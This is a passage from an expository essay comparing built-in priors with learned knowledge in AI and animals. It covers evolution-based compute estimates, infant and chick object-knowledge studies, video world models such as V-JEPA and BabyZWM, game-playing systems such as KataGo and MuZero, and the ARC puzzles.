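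The amount of computing behind the human prior also looks very large by the break-even formula. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so to break even on 10⁴¹ FLOPs, the prior would need to have saved each person 10³⁰ FLOPs, a million times what a brain does in 30 years. This may not be absurd, because nobody knows how much a brain with no inherited structure would have to compute. But the whole total shouldn't be attributed to humans, since other animals use much of the same inheritance and had to run their nervous systems anyway to stay alive.

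### What the estimates leave out

Sempere objects that Cotra counts the computation done by animals' neurons but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a simulation of evolution would likewise have to run the world its animals live in. He doesn't know how much computation this would add. The lower of his examples is the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs a second. Running one such world for all of evolutionary time would add about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, which is negligible next to the total of 10⁴¹. But running a separate world for each of 10²¹ worms would raise the total about 50-million-fold.

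*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection further. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and a better heart or gut matters as much as a better brain, so there is no reason to count only what neurons do. The essay proposes counting one operation per second for every atom in living things and their surroundings. (Its total is 10⁷⁰ operations, but the numbers it multiplies come to 10⁶⁰.) This is hard to accept as an estimate of the necessary computation, because most of those atoms could have moved differently without changing which animals survived. Sempere's point is still sound for anyone who plans to rerun evolution. It matters less to an engineer who can train a system on recordings of the real world, because the physical processes they record don't have to be simulated.

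Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the lifetime figure deserves much more weight if three assumptions are true: human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm, that algorithm differs fundamentally from today's deep networks, and people will eventually understand it. He says he doesn't fully hold these assumptions. If they are true, a computer running the algorithm should need about as much experience as a person does. Cotra doubted the lifetime figure partly because companies could already afford that much computing and had not produced such a system. Byrnes replies that they couldn't have run the algorithm because nobody knows it yet.

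He also rejects the thousandfold allowance for inefficiency. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second is already an estimate of what a *computer* would need to imitate a brain, so a further penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects the true requirement to be lower still, because a programmer who understands a circuit needn't simulate its cells. A single line of code that computes a sine wave might replace thirty neurons that produce a steady rhythm.

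The argument about double counting is convincing, but the conclusion depends on his assumptions and leaves out the work of finding the algorithm. If evolution found it, that work is part of the 10⁴¹. If researchers figure it out by studying brains, it takes years of labour and failed experiments.

Researchers might need far less computing than evolution used, because evolution favoured whatever left more offspring, which for most animals meant better digestion, camouflage or resistance to disease rather than intelligence. On Cotra's assumptions, nearly all the computing went into keeping worm-like creatures alive. Natural selection also lacks anything like gradient descent. In a network with a million weights, backpropagation finds the slope for every weight with about three times the arithmetic of running the network once. A search that changes one weight at a time and tests the result would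 have to run the network a million times to find the same slopes. Shuvaev and colleagues call evolution a slow and inefficient algorithm that succeeded through vast numbers and hundreds of millions of years.

This suggests that 10⁴¹ is far more than a deliberate search would need. But Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that it could be too low. Creatures able to ask how hard it was to evolve intelligence will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it failed on a billion others, so we can't conclude from our own existence that 10⁴¹ operations are usually enough. They looked for better evidence in abilities that evolved more than once, such as problem-solving in crows and octopuses. The last common ancestor of crows, octopuses and humans had a very simple nervous system. Such cases suggest that evolution can get much of the way to intelligence without extraordinary luck, though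 they are weaker evidence about the last steps, which only humans have taken.

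## Can a child's experience teach how objects behave?

Human babies are far more helpless than colts or spiders, but by five months they seem to expect a hidden object to stay where it is. They may have inherited this expectation or learned it by watching. If a network can learn it from as much video as a child's eyes take in, engineers have less reason to build it in.

### Core knowledge and looking time

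The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known advocate of the core knowledge hypothesis. She argues that infants have a separate system for each subject, and that the one for objects leads them to expect an object to move as one piece, follow a continuous path, and not pass through other objects. A baby would still have to learn what cups and cats are, but not that they are solid.

Babies can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then they put a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box, and stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other, it swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked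 longer at the full swing, even though they had just grown bored with that same movement. The simplest explanation is that they expected the box to still be there.

Psychologists call this method *violation of expectation*. Critics point out that babies may look longer for other reasons. For example, a baby who is not yet fully bored may prefer a familiar movement to a new one. Even if the babies did expect the box to be there, they may have learned to expect it. A five-month-old who has been awake ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of experience.

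Newborn animals provide better evidence of inborn knowledge. In 2011, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that newly hatched chicks looked for a hidden object behind a screen large enough to conceal it, although the chicks had never seen one object hide another.

The rival view is that general learning is enough. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants gradually construct the idea of a lasting object, largely through their own actions. Researchers can't test this by raising a baby without experience, but they can train a network with no built-in knowledge of objects on a known amount of video. If the network learns how objects behave, the video contains enough information for at least one kind of learner, though this would not prove that babies learn the same way.

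### Two models with some knowledge built in

In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman asked how a program could learn to recognise hands in unlabelled video. This is difficult because hands constantly change shape and take up little of the picture. They built in a single cue, the "mover" event, in which something moving reaches something still, which then moves or changes. A program can detect this by comparing neighbouring patches over a few frames, without any concept of a hand.

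In ordinary scenes, the mover is usually a hand. The program collected these patches as examples and learned from them to recognise hands that were not moving anything. It then used hands to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so each time a hand touched something, the program had a picture of a face and the direction that person was probably looking. Like the extra lamps in the staircase problem, the cue split one hard search into easy stages.

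Ten years later, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether treating a scene as separate objects helps a network. Their network, PLATO, watched simulated videos of simple shapes and predicted what each object would do next. After training, its predictions were less accurate when something impossible happened, such as an object vanishing behind a pillar, than when the objects behaved normally. Networks that learned from the same videos without the division into objects did much worse. But the simulator gave PLATO the outline of every object, and finding those outlines may be a large part of what a baby has to learn.

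### Testing whether a network is surprised

Researchers now use violation of expectation to test networks as well. A network cannot look longer at an event, so they measure its prediction error. Suppose a network describes each moment t of a video by a list of numbers z_t, and predicted the list ẑ_t from the moments before. Its surprise over T moments is the average distance between the two:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert$$

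The test uses pairs of videos that are identical except for one impossible event. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out the other side in only one. The network is right about a pair if S is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would get about 50 percent right.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave this test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers, and its predictor fills in the numbers for parts of the video hidden during training. Because V-JEPA predicts these numbers instead of pixels, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of leaves. V-JEPA has no built-in list of objects and is not given their outlines.

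V-JEPA judged 98 percent of the pairs correctly in IntPhys, a collection of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 and 62 percent on two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel, and was the only method that clearly beat untrained networks on all three. A network that predicted pixels and two large models that answer questions about videos in words did little better than untrained networks. These are best-case scores because Garrido and colleagues chose how much video each method saw before predicting, separately for each kind of test, to maximize accuracy.

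V-JEPA learned some regularities better than others. A smaller version correctly judged 86 percent of the IntPhys pairs that tested whether objects continue to exist, compared with 51 percent for untrained networks. But on GRASP it was no better than an untrained network at detecting when one object passed through another or when objects collided unrealistically. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be rare in the training videos, that the network may process too few frames per second to follow them, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself.

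### Little video, many repetitions

The amount of video mattered little. Garrido and colleagues trained networks on random parts of a collection of about 15 years of tutorial videos, such as cooking lessons. A network trained on only 128 hours, about as long as a baby is awake in two weeks, still scored over 70 percent on every property they considered in IntPhys.

But using less data did not reduce the computation. Every training run processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, or about 263,000 hours, so the network trained on 128 hours saw them about 2,000 times. At ten waking hours a day, a person would need 72 years to see that much video. Garrido and colleagues kept the total fixed to make the comparison fair, and fewer repetitions might have been enough. The result therefore shows that the network can learn from little data, but leaves open whether it can do so with little computation.

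As with parity, the kind of training data mattered more than the amount. Networks trained only on short video clips of simple actions, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored almost at chance, while those trained on tutorials did best.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network does not need hardwired core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. This seems fair for the regularities V-JEPA learned in simple scenes, such as the persistence of hidden objects, but less convincing for solidity, one of the central principles in Spelke's account.

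### A harder test

A few months later, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) published *IntPhys 2*, a more difficult set of videos. The scenes are realistic, with shadows, detailed backgrounds and, in many videos, a moving camera. In every scene, something goes out of view, often for longer than in earlier tests.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either carries straight on or changes course. Carrying straight on is possible only when there is no obstacle. A network that reacts only to the obstacle, or only to the ball's course, will therefore be right half the time.

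Three people rated each video in the main set, and their majority judgment was correct for 96.44 percent of the videos. The best network Bordes and colleagues tested, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 percent. Its predecessor, V-JEPA, scored 53.75 percent, though it had scored 98 percent on the first IntPhys.

Limited memory may explain much of this apparent failure to understand objects. The videos last about ten seconds, and V-JEPA typically takes in 16 frames at a time. At 30 frames a second, 16 consecutive frames cover about half a second. If a ball disappears before the first of those frames, even a network that understood physics could not work out that the ball should come back. Spreading the 16 frames over the whole video leaves gaps of more than half a second, which makes movement jerky and harder to predict.

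The people who took the test also had years more experience than an infant, so their scores show that the videos are clear enough to judge, but not how much of the required knowledge is inborn.

### Would a child's own view help?

Most networks learn from videos that look very different from what a baby sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a version of V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week. They compared it with three other networks on the IntPhys 2 benchmark.

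| Network | Training video | Hours of video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | 1.73 million | 0.52 |
| A network that predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 472 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials | 128 | 0.54 |

V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 3,600 times as much video as the SAYCam network, but did hardly better. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or kind of video may not be enough, and suggest that learners also need information about their own actions.

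The scores support a weaker conclusion, because all four are too close to chance to show whether one kind of video teaches more than another. Su and colleagues also found that the networks' surprise rose and fell in almost the same way during the possible and impossible videos, so small random differences could decide which one scored higher. And 472 hours is much less than a child sees. Each child in SAYCam supplied between 137 and 194 hours, about two or three weeks of waking life.

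The last row is the most informative because its network, one of those Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of tutorials, had scored over 70 percent on the simple scenes of IntPhys. The same network, with the same training, can therefore pass one test of intuitive physics and fail another.

### BabyZWM

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes BabyZWM, a much more successful network that learned from similar video. It trained on 868 hours from the head cameras of 34 children, most of them between five months and three years old.

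BabyZWM learns from pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It receives the whole first frame but only a tenth of the second frame, about 102 randomly chosen patches out of 1,024, and has to predict the rest. The visible patches are too few to show what the objects look like, so the network must take their appearance from the first frame. It can use the visible patches to infer how the objects and the camera have moved. The task therefore pushes the network to separate appearance from motion.

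Aw and colleagues then get answers from the trained network by slightly changing its input and seeing how its prediction changes.

1. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they put a white dot on it in the first frame and find where the dot appears in the predicted second frame.
2. To judge depth, they follow points between the views of two side-by-side cameras. Near points shift more than far ones.
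3. To outline an object, they move one small patch of it and see which other parts of the picture move too.

None of these steps needs labelled examples. BabyZWM still came close to systems trained with labels at tracking points in real videos, and matched some of them at outlining objects. It picked the farther of two points with over 90 percent accuracy. The comparisons favoured BabyZWM in some ways. Aw and colleagues gave every system just two frames, although one of the others normally tracks points through a whole video. In the depth test, BabyZWM had two camera views, while most of the other systems had only one. The one system with both two views and labelled training did better than BabyZWM.

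A version that learned from only 132 hours of one child's video performed about as well on most tasks. So did networks that saw that child's video only once, roughly in the order it was recorded. A child can only learn from experience in the order it happens, but many networks forget what they learned earlier when they are trained that way.

### How much of BabyZWM is built in

To test whether the split between appearance and motion was responsible for BabyZWM's results, Aw and colleagues trained another version that saw 55 percent of each frame. BabyZWM saw all of one frame and 10 percent of the other, so both versions received the same total amount. The 55 percent version did substantially worse. So the built-in split matters, even though it is only a rule about which patches to hide.

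The scores also depend on how answers are extracted from the network. Aw and colleagues tried a simpler method on the smaller BabyZWM, matching patches that the network represents in similar ways. The score for following points fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and accuracy at judging depth fell from 94 to 87 percent.

The hiding rule relies on a fact about the world, that objects usually keep their appearance when they move, so this prior is partly content even though it looks like machinery. The third procedure builds in more content by treating whatever moves together as one object, which is close to Spelke's principle that an object moves as one piece. The network learns from video which parts of a picture move together, but people supplied the rule that those parts form an object.

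Aw and colleagues accept that their procedures count as innate. They describe the model as a small fixed scaffold with learned contents, and argue that its success challenges the view that infants need extensive inborn knowledge. The scaffold is short enough to pass easily through Zador's genomic bottleneck. They also suggest that a search like evolution could find this kind of structure, which would make it an example of Sutton's "bitter lesson" rather than an exception. That may be true, but the search is still necessary, and in this case the researchers did it.

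### What BabyZWM's training took

Training the smaller BabyZWM, with 170 million weights, took about 352 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI. The larger one, with a billion weights, took about 1,536 hours. Each trained on about 102 million pairs of frames, equivalent to about 950 hours of video, or 95 days of a young child's waking life.

We can turn this into a rough number of FLOPs. At about six FLOPs per weight for each of the 2,048 patches in a pair, the smaller network needed

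$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{8}) \times 2{,}048 \times (1.02 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

The same calculation for the larger network gives about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, a human brain performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs in 950 hours. A child's brain therefore has enough computing power for this much learning, although it also uses that power for many other things at the same time.

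Some abilities appeared long before training ended. Aw and colleagues recorded when each one reached 80 percent of its total improvement. Depth reached that point after 4.6 percent of the training (about 44 hours of video) and the physics test after 8.7 percent (about 83 hours). Following points took 17.4 percent, and outlining objects took 69.8 percent. As they point out, the order partly reflects how hard each test is, so it may not match the order in which children learn.

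If these figures are roughly right, building in the finished knowledge would have saved at most a few hundred chip-hours for the smaller network. That is little by the standards of large AI systems, and a company could copy the trained network afterwards. But this estimate covers only simple, short-term regularities, and learning longer-term ones could take much more computing.

### Why the results do not conflict

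BabyZWM scored close to 100 percent on most parts of its physics test, while every network in the comparison by Su and colleagues scored close to chance, but the two tests require very different things.

| Test | What the network has to do | How well networks did |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Be more surprised by the impossible video, in simple scenes | V-JEPA: 98% |
| IntPhys 2 | Do the same in realistic scenes, where objects go out of view, often for longer | V-JEPA 2: 57.5%, the best of those tested |
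| BabyZWM's physics test | Predict what happens to one or two objects when a hand moves | BabyZWM: near 100% on most parts |

In the third test, the network receives a picture of a hand with one or two objects on a table, and a patch that shows where the hand goes next. It predicts the next picture. If the hand pushes one block into another, the second block should move, and if the hand pulls away a support, the object on top should fall. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. This standard is lenient because a network can pass by moving the right object only part of the way, so Aw and colleagues added a finer score. It ranked the networks in the same order.

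The test leaves out object permanence, the best-known piece of core knowledge and the one that the drawbridge experiment tested. Aw and colleagues considered including it, but decided that object permanence tasks mostly test working memory. BabyZWM has not learned object permanence, because it sees only two frames and so could not remember a ball that rolled behind a sofa five seconds earlier.

V-JEPA 2's scores vary widely from test to test. Versions of it scored close to 100 percent on most parts of the hand test, 87 percent on IntPhys, and between 52 and 57.5 percent on IntPhys 2. Its training was the same for each test, so a claim that video can or cannot teach intuitive physics means little unless it specifies which physics, and over how long a time.

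Aw and colleagues also trained a version of V-JEPA 2 on the same 868 hours of children's video, and it did clearly worse on the hand test than BabyZWM. The scores are not exactly comparable, because V-JEPA 2 predicts lists of numbers and BabyZWM predicts pixels. The ordinary V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, did about as well as BabyZWM. On this test, the built-in split between appearance and motion greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but the advantage disappeared once V-JEPA 2 had trained on enough video. Both scored near the maximum, so a harder test might still show a difference.

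The failures on IntPhys 2 may show only that a learner needs a memory that can retain information for ten seconds, so they do not show that it needs inborn knowledge of permanence. A need for longer memory would favour building in machinery rather than content. To find out, someone would have to give a network a longer memory, train it on a child's video, and test it on permanence again.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

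Comparisons between babies and networks are weakened because nobody knows everything a baby has seen, but researchers can control what a chick sees. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used an earlier experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with two display screens. For a week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees, although retinal waves may have given their visual systems some practice before they hatched.

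Chicks become attached to the first thing they see, so in the second week the researchers showed this object from a new angle on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object for all 11 new ranges of angles. Recognizing the object was difficult because a change of angle could alter the picture more than a change of object did.

Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 small pictures from the viewpoint of a simulated chick as it moved around. They used these to train vision transformers to give similar descriptions to pictures taken within 300 milliseconds of each other. This task builds in a small prior about the world, that what a chick sees at one moment is usually still there at the next.

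The trained transformers recognised the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did, or better. Convolutional networks trained in the same way did about 7 percent better than the transformers, so convolution's built-in structure helped but was not necessary for the task.

Whether the networks used more data than a chick depends on whether repeated pictures count. The networks had 80,000 different pictures, which is a little over two hours of looking at ten pictures a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 pictures on its first day, or about three million in a week. But the networks went through their pictures 100 times, which makes eight million presentations, more than the estimate for a newborn's first week.

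Unlike the chicks, the networks also had help from labelled pictures. Pandey and colleagues got each network's answer through a simple classifier, which they trained on labelled pictures of both objects. In the main test, these pictures covered 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. In a stricter test, the classifier learned from one range and was tested on the other 11, and the networks still did about as well as the chicks. With no labels, a network stayed above chance. The result is good evidence that general learning can produce this kind of recognition from very limited experience, but recognising an object from a new angle is a different ability from knowing that it still exists when hidden.

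### Does it help to interact with objects?

Children also push, drop and stack things. Both Garrido and colleagues and Su and colleagues suggest that their networks may have failed because they could only watch. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), using models that take in pictures and text and answer in words.

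They showed a model pictures of small towers of blocks and asked it, for example, how far to move a badly placed block to make the tower stable. One copy learned by trial and error. It gave 16 answers for each picture, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. Another copy learned from the correct answers. Each learned from 10,000 pictures in 10,000 steps on a single chip, but the trial-and-error copy had to generate many more answers.

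Both copies learned their own task almost perfectly, but neither could reliably do anything else. When the task was to straighten the top block of a tower, each earned nearly the full reward of 20. When the misplaced block was on the floor beside the tower and had to be moved farther sideways, both earned slightly less than zero. After training to judge whether a tower was stable, they correctly judged about 60 and 59 percent of 100 photographs of real wooden towers, fewer than people do.

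A few results suggested that the models had learned something more general. An older model that had practised moving blocks later learned to judge stability in fewer steps than one that had not. When the same older model learned two tasks in sequence by trial and error, it could still do both, but a copy trained on correct answers quickly got worse at the first task.

The experiment is a weak test of what interaction does for a child. The models had already learned from large amounts of text and pictures, and the new training adjusted only small sets of added weights. In the main experiments, a model gave one answer and received a reward, but never saw what happened to the tower. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried a version in which the model saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own. It learned that task well, but then could not do the single-picture version.

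Interaction helps a learner find some regularities. For example, the simulated head of Philipona and colleagues could not have found the number of dimensions of space without moving. A child who stacks blocks can also see the results of its own movements and feel how heavy each block is.

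## Games and puzzles in which prior knowledge can be removed

Games and puzzles let researchers separate prior knowledge from the task more cleanly than most other experiments do. Researchers can't remove an adult's knowledge of objects, but they can make it useless in a game by changing how the game looks without changing its rules or goal. With a game-playing program, they can remove one piece of built-in knowledge, retrain the program and measure the difference.

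### A video game with its cues hidden

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a small game in which a figure has to climb ladders, jump over spikes and dodge an angry pink creature to fetch a key and take it to a door. Players knew only that they should use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version of the game, and nobody played twice.

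Dubey and colleagues varied what the players could see from version to version. They hid the items' meanings by turning the key, door, spikes and creature into plain coloured blocks. They then hid the objects by covering every spot on the platforms with similar blocks, so the real items no longer stood out. They hid *affordances*, the actions a thing allows, by filling the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. Finally, they gave every platform and ladder a different texture, so recognising one did not help a player recognise the next.

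| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meanings hidden | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Meanings swapped (ice cream for spikes, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Affordances and similarity hidden | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Meanings and objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All four hidden | 20 | 40 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the idea of an object, as something distinct and worth investigating, matters most. But the comparison is a little uneven, because they hid objects and similarity in games that already lacked another cue. Hiding objects added 3.4 minutes to a 4.3-minute game, and hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes to a 4.7-minute game. Hiding objects still added the most minutes, but hiding affordances slowed players most in proportion, multiplying their time by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for objects.

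The cues can also partly replace one another. The delays from hiding each of the four separately add up to 11.7 minutes, but hiding everything at once added 18.2 minutes. The second figure may be too low, because many people gave up on that version and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing.

Other kinds of knowledge mattered less. When Dubey and colleagues turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, players took about three minutes. Players were slower when objects had swapped meanings than when the meanings were hidden, so wrong knowledge slowed them more than missing knowledge did.

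A brain computes at much the same rate whether or not the player is stuck, so playing time is a rough measure of computing as well as of data. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, the extra 18 minutes come to about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. A player would have to save that much in about 12,000 games to make up for the computing in one year of a child's waking life. Learning about objects is worthwhile because people use the knowledge all day, since the saving in any one game is too small to justify it.

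### What the learning program lost

Dubey and colleagues also tested the altered games on a reinforcement-learning program with no knowledge of keys or ladders, which should slow down too if the changes simply made the games visually harder. The program is rewarded for reaching situations it can't yet predict. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to its performance. Hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its convolutional network was built to treat things that look alike as alike.

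In an earlier comparison on the same small game, people finished in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers hid meanings and affordances. The program needed about four million either way, roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed with those cues and 600 times as many as they needed without them. The gap that remained without the cues must have come partly from people's other knowledge, such as what gravity does and that games have goals, and partly from their better learning machinery, but the experiment can't separate the two.

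Knowledge also narrowed what people tried. In a game with a robot, a princess and several invisible rewards, 30 players headed straight for the princess, and reaching her ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The players were adults, so the results don't show which knowledge they were born with. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants seem to acquire a notion of objects first, then similarity, and only later meanings and affordances, which roughly matches the order of importance in their game. That order would fit equally well with an inborn notion of objects or one that babies learn early because they can use it everywhere.

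### How much knowledge of Go is worth

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the other. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned Go in 2017 without using human games. Its network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores hundreds of continuations, and the network is trained to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of the game. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so each round gives the network better moves to imitate.

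DeepMind's main run to learn Go from random play used the equivalent of 41 years on one of Google's AI chips. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version, used about 74 years on a V100, an Nvidia graphics chip. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that also began with random play but overtook ELF after the equivalent of 1.4 years on a V100, about a fiftieth of the computing ELF used.

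To find out where the saving came from, Wu removed one improvement at a time, trained for about two days, and compared how much training each version needed to reach the same strength.

| What Wu removed | Specific to Go? | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who ends up owning each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
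| Go-specific inputs and two shortcuts for ending games | Yes | 1.55 times |
| Mixing many quick searches with a few long ones | No | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then discounting the bad ones | No | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, the two Go-specific changes save a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones about 3.6:

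$$2.6 \times 3.6 \approx 9.1$$

That leaves a factor of about 5.5 out of the total of 50. Wu thinks the short runs underestimate several of the improvements, and that some of the rest comes from differences in software and equipment. So the handmade inputs account for only a small part of the total saving in computing.

These inputs save computing without adding information. One counts a group's *liberties*, the empty points beside it, which matter because a group with none is removed from the board. Another marks *ladders*, in which one player chases and captures a group through a long series of forced moves. A network could learn to work out both from the stones and the rules, as AlphaZero had to, but KataGo receives them as inputs. If the price of computing halves every two years, a factor of 1.55 is equivalent to about 15 months of falling prices.

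Predicting the owner of each point helped for a different reason. A loss shows only that the network went wrong somewhere, whereas a map of who owned each point shows which part of the board it misjudged. Like the extra lamps in the staircase problem, the map breaks one hard question into easier ones. Wu suggests using the same method wherever a result is made up of separate parts, so the idea behind this Go-specific change is a general one.

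Sutton counted Go among the games in which search and learning beat human knowledge. KataGo is consistent with this, since it also learns by search and self-play, but it shows that a little built-in knowledge can still reduce the computing such a system needs. Wu's comparisons stopped after two days, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals, so they don't establish whether the Go-specific inputs help as much later in training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had trained for over 15,000 V100 days. That is about 29 times the original run, though still less than ELF used.

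### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero and KataGo search with a perfect simulator, which applies the rules of the game to find the position after each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the simulator from the search. In their program, MuZero, one network turns the board into a list of numbers, a second predicts how a move will change the list, and a third uses the list to predict the promising moves and the likely winner. The list doesn't have to describe where the pieces are, so MuZero can represent the game in whatever way helps it to plan.

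MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and played slightly better than it at Go. Its learned model also remained effective in searches a hundred times longer than those used in training.

MuZero needed little more computing than AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that a search takes about as much computing in both. By a rough count, MuZero's search takes less arithmetic, because its network has 16 main blocks of layers to AlphaZero's 20. Learning takes nearly five times as much arithmetic per position, because the network predicts five moves ahead for every training position and so runs six times instead of once. But choosing a single move takes 800 runs of the network. If training used each position once, learning from it would take only about 2 percent as much computing as choosing the move.

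Perfect knowledge of the rules therefore saved very little, although the rules are short and exact and never change. They are also easy to learn, because every move shows what they allow. Good strategy is much harder to find, because a mistake may not matter until a hundred moves later, and knowing the rules doesn't help with that.

MuZero still needed a simulator to play out the actual games, determine the winner, and list the legal moves in the current position. It did without the rules only when searching through possible future moves. For a robot, the physical world would replace the simulator, but the robot could not play millions of games in it.

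MuZero's results were less even on 57 Atari video games. It set new records, but longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulated steps, presumably because its model of those games was less accurate. A version designed to make better use of experience still needed 200 million frames of each game, about 39 days of continuous play.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

A program that has played Go for the equivalent of many lifetimes may beat every human and still be a slow learner. The computer scientist François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines it as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks, taking account of how far those tasks differ from what it has met before. In outline, for each task,

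$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

with an average over a whole range of tasks. Of two people who play draughts equally well, one who learned it in ten games shows more intelligence than one who memorised a book of positions. Computing does not appear in the formula, so a system that thinks for a week about one example can score as well as one that answers at once.

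Chollet also argued that comparing AI fairly with people requires tasks that rely on the same priors people have. His test, ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), therefore avoids words and cultural knowledge and assumes only core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. For example, the largest shape might slide until it touches a wall.

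*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained below 20 percent until 2024, when the winner of a competition that limited computing power reached 55.5 percent. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

### Two small systems

CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), starts each puzzle with random weights and no earlier training. It searches for the shortest description of that puzzle, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. The network generates all the grids, including the missing one, and training reduces the number of bits needed to specify its output and correct its mistakes. A rule that explains the known grids is usually shorter than a list of their pixels, and the same rule fills in the missing grid.

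The network has only about 76,000 weights and solves about 20 percent of the public evaluation puzzles, taking around 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. Its designers call the architecture "heavily engineered". It treats colours as interchangeable, handles rotated and reflected grids in matching ways, and has special operations for passing information along rows, columns and diagonals. So people supplied much of the knowledge about space that a child or a pretrained model would bring. The 20 minutes do not include the work they did to find out which operations help.

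Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, put much less into the network. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights in two layers, and it uses them again and again to improve a draft answer. If x is the puzzle, y the draft and z a scratchpad, the network f repeats

$$z \leftarrow f(z,\; y + x)$$

several times, then updates the draft with

$$y \leftarrow f(y,\; z)$$

and starts again. The built-in assumption is that an answer comes from many rounds of the same kind of correction, as when someone solving a sudoku fills in one square and then looks at the others again. This is machinery and contains nothing about objects. It also keeps the network small without making each answer equally cheap, because the same weights run many times.

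The model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Training for ARC took about three days on four H100 chips, or at most about 10²¹ FLOPs, several hundred thousand times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The training data supplied knowledge about the puzzles through up to a thousand altered copies of each one, with colours exchanged and grids rotated or flipped. The model also trained on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, but not on the test answers.

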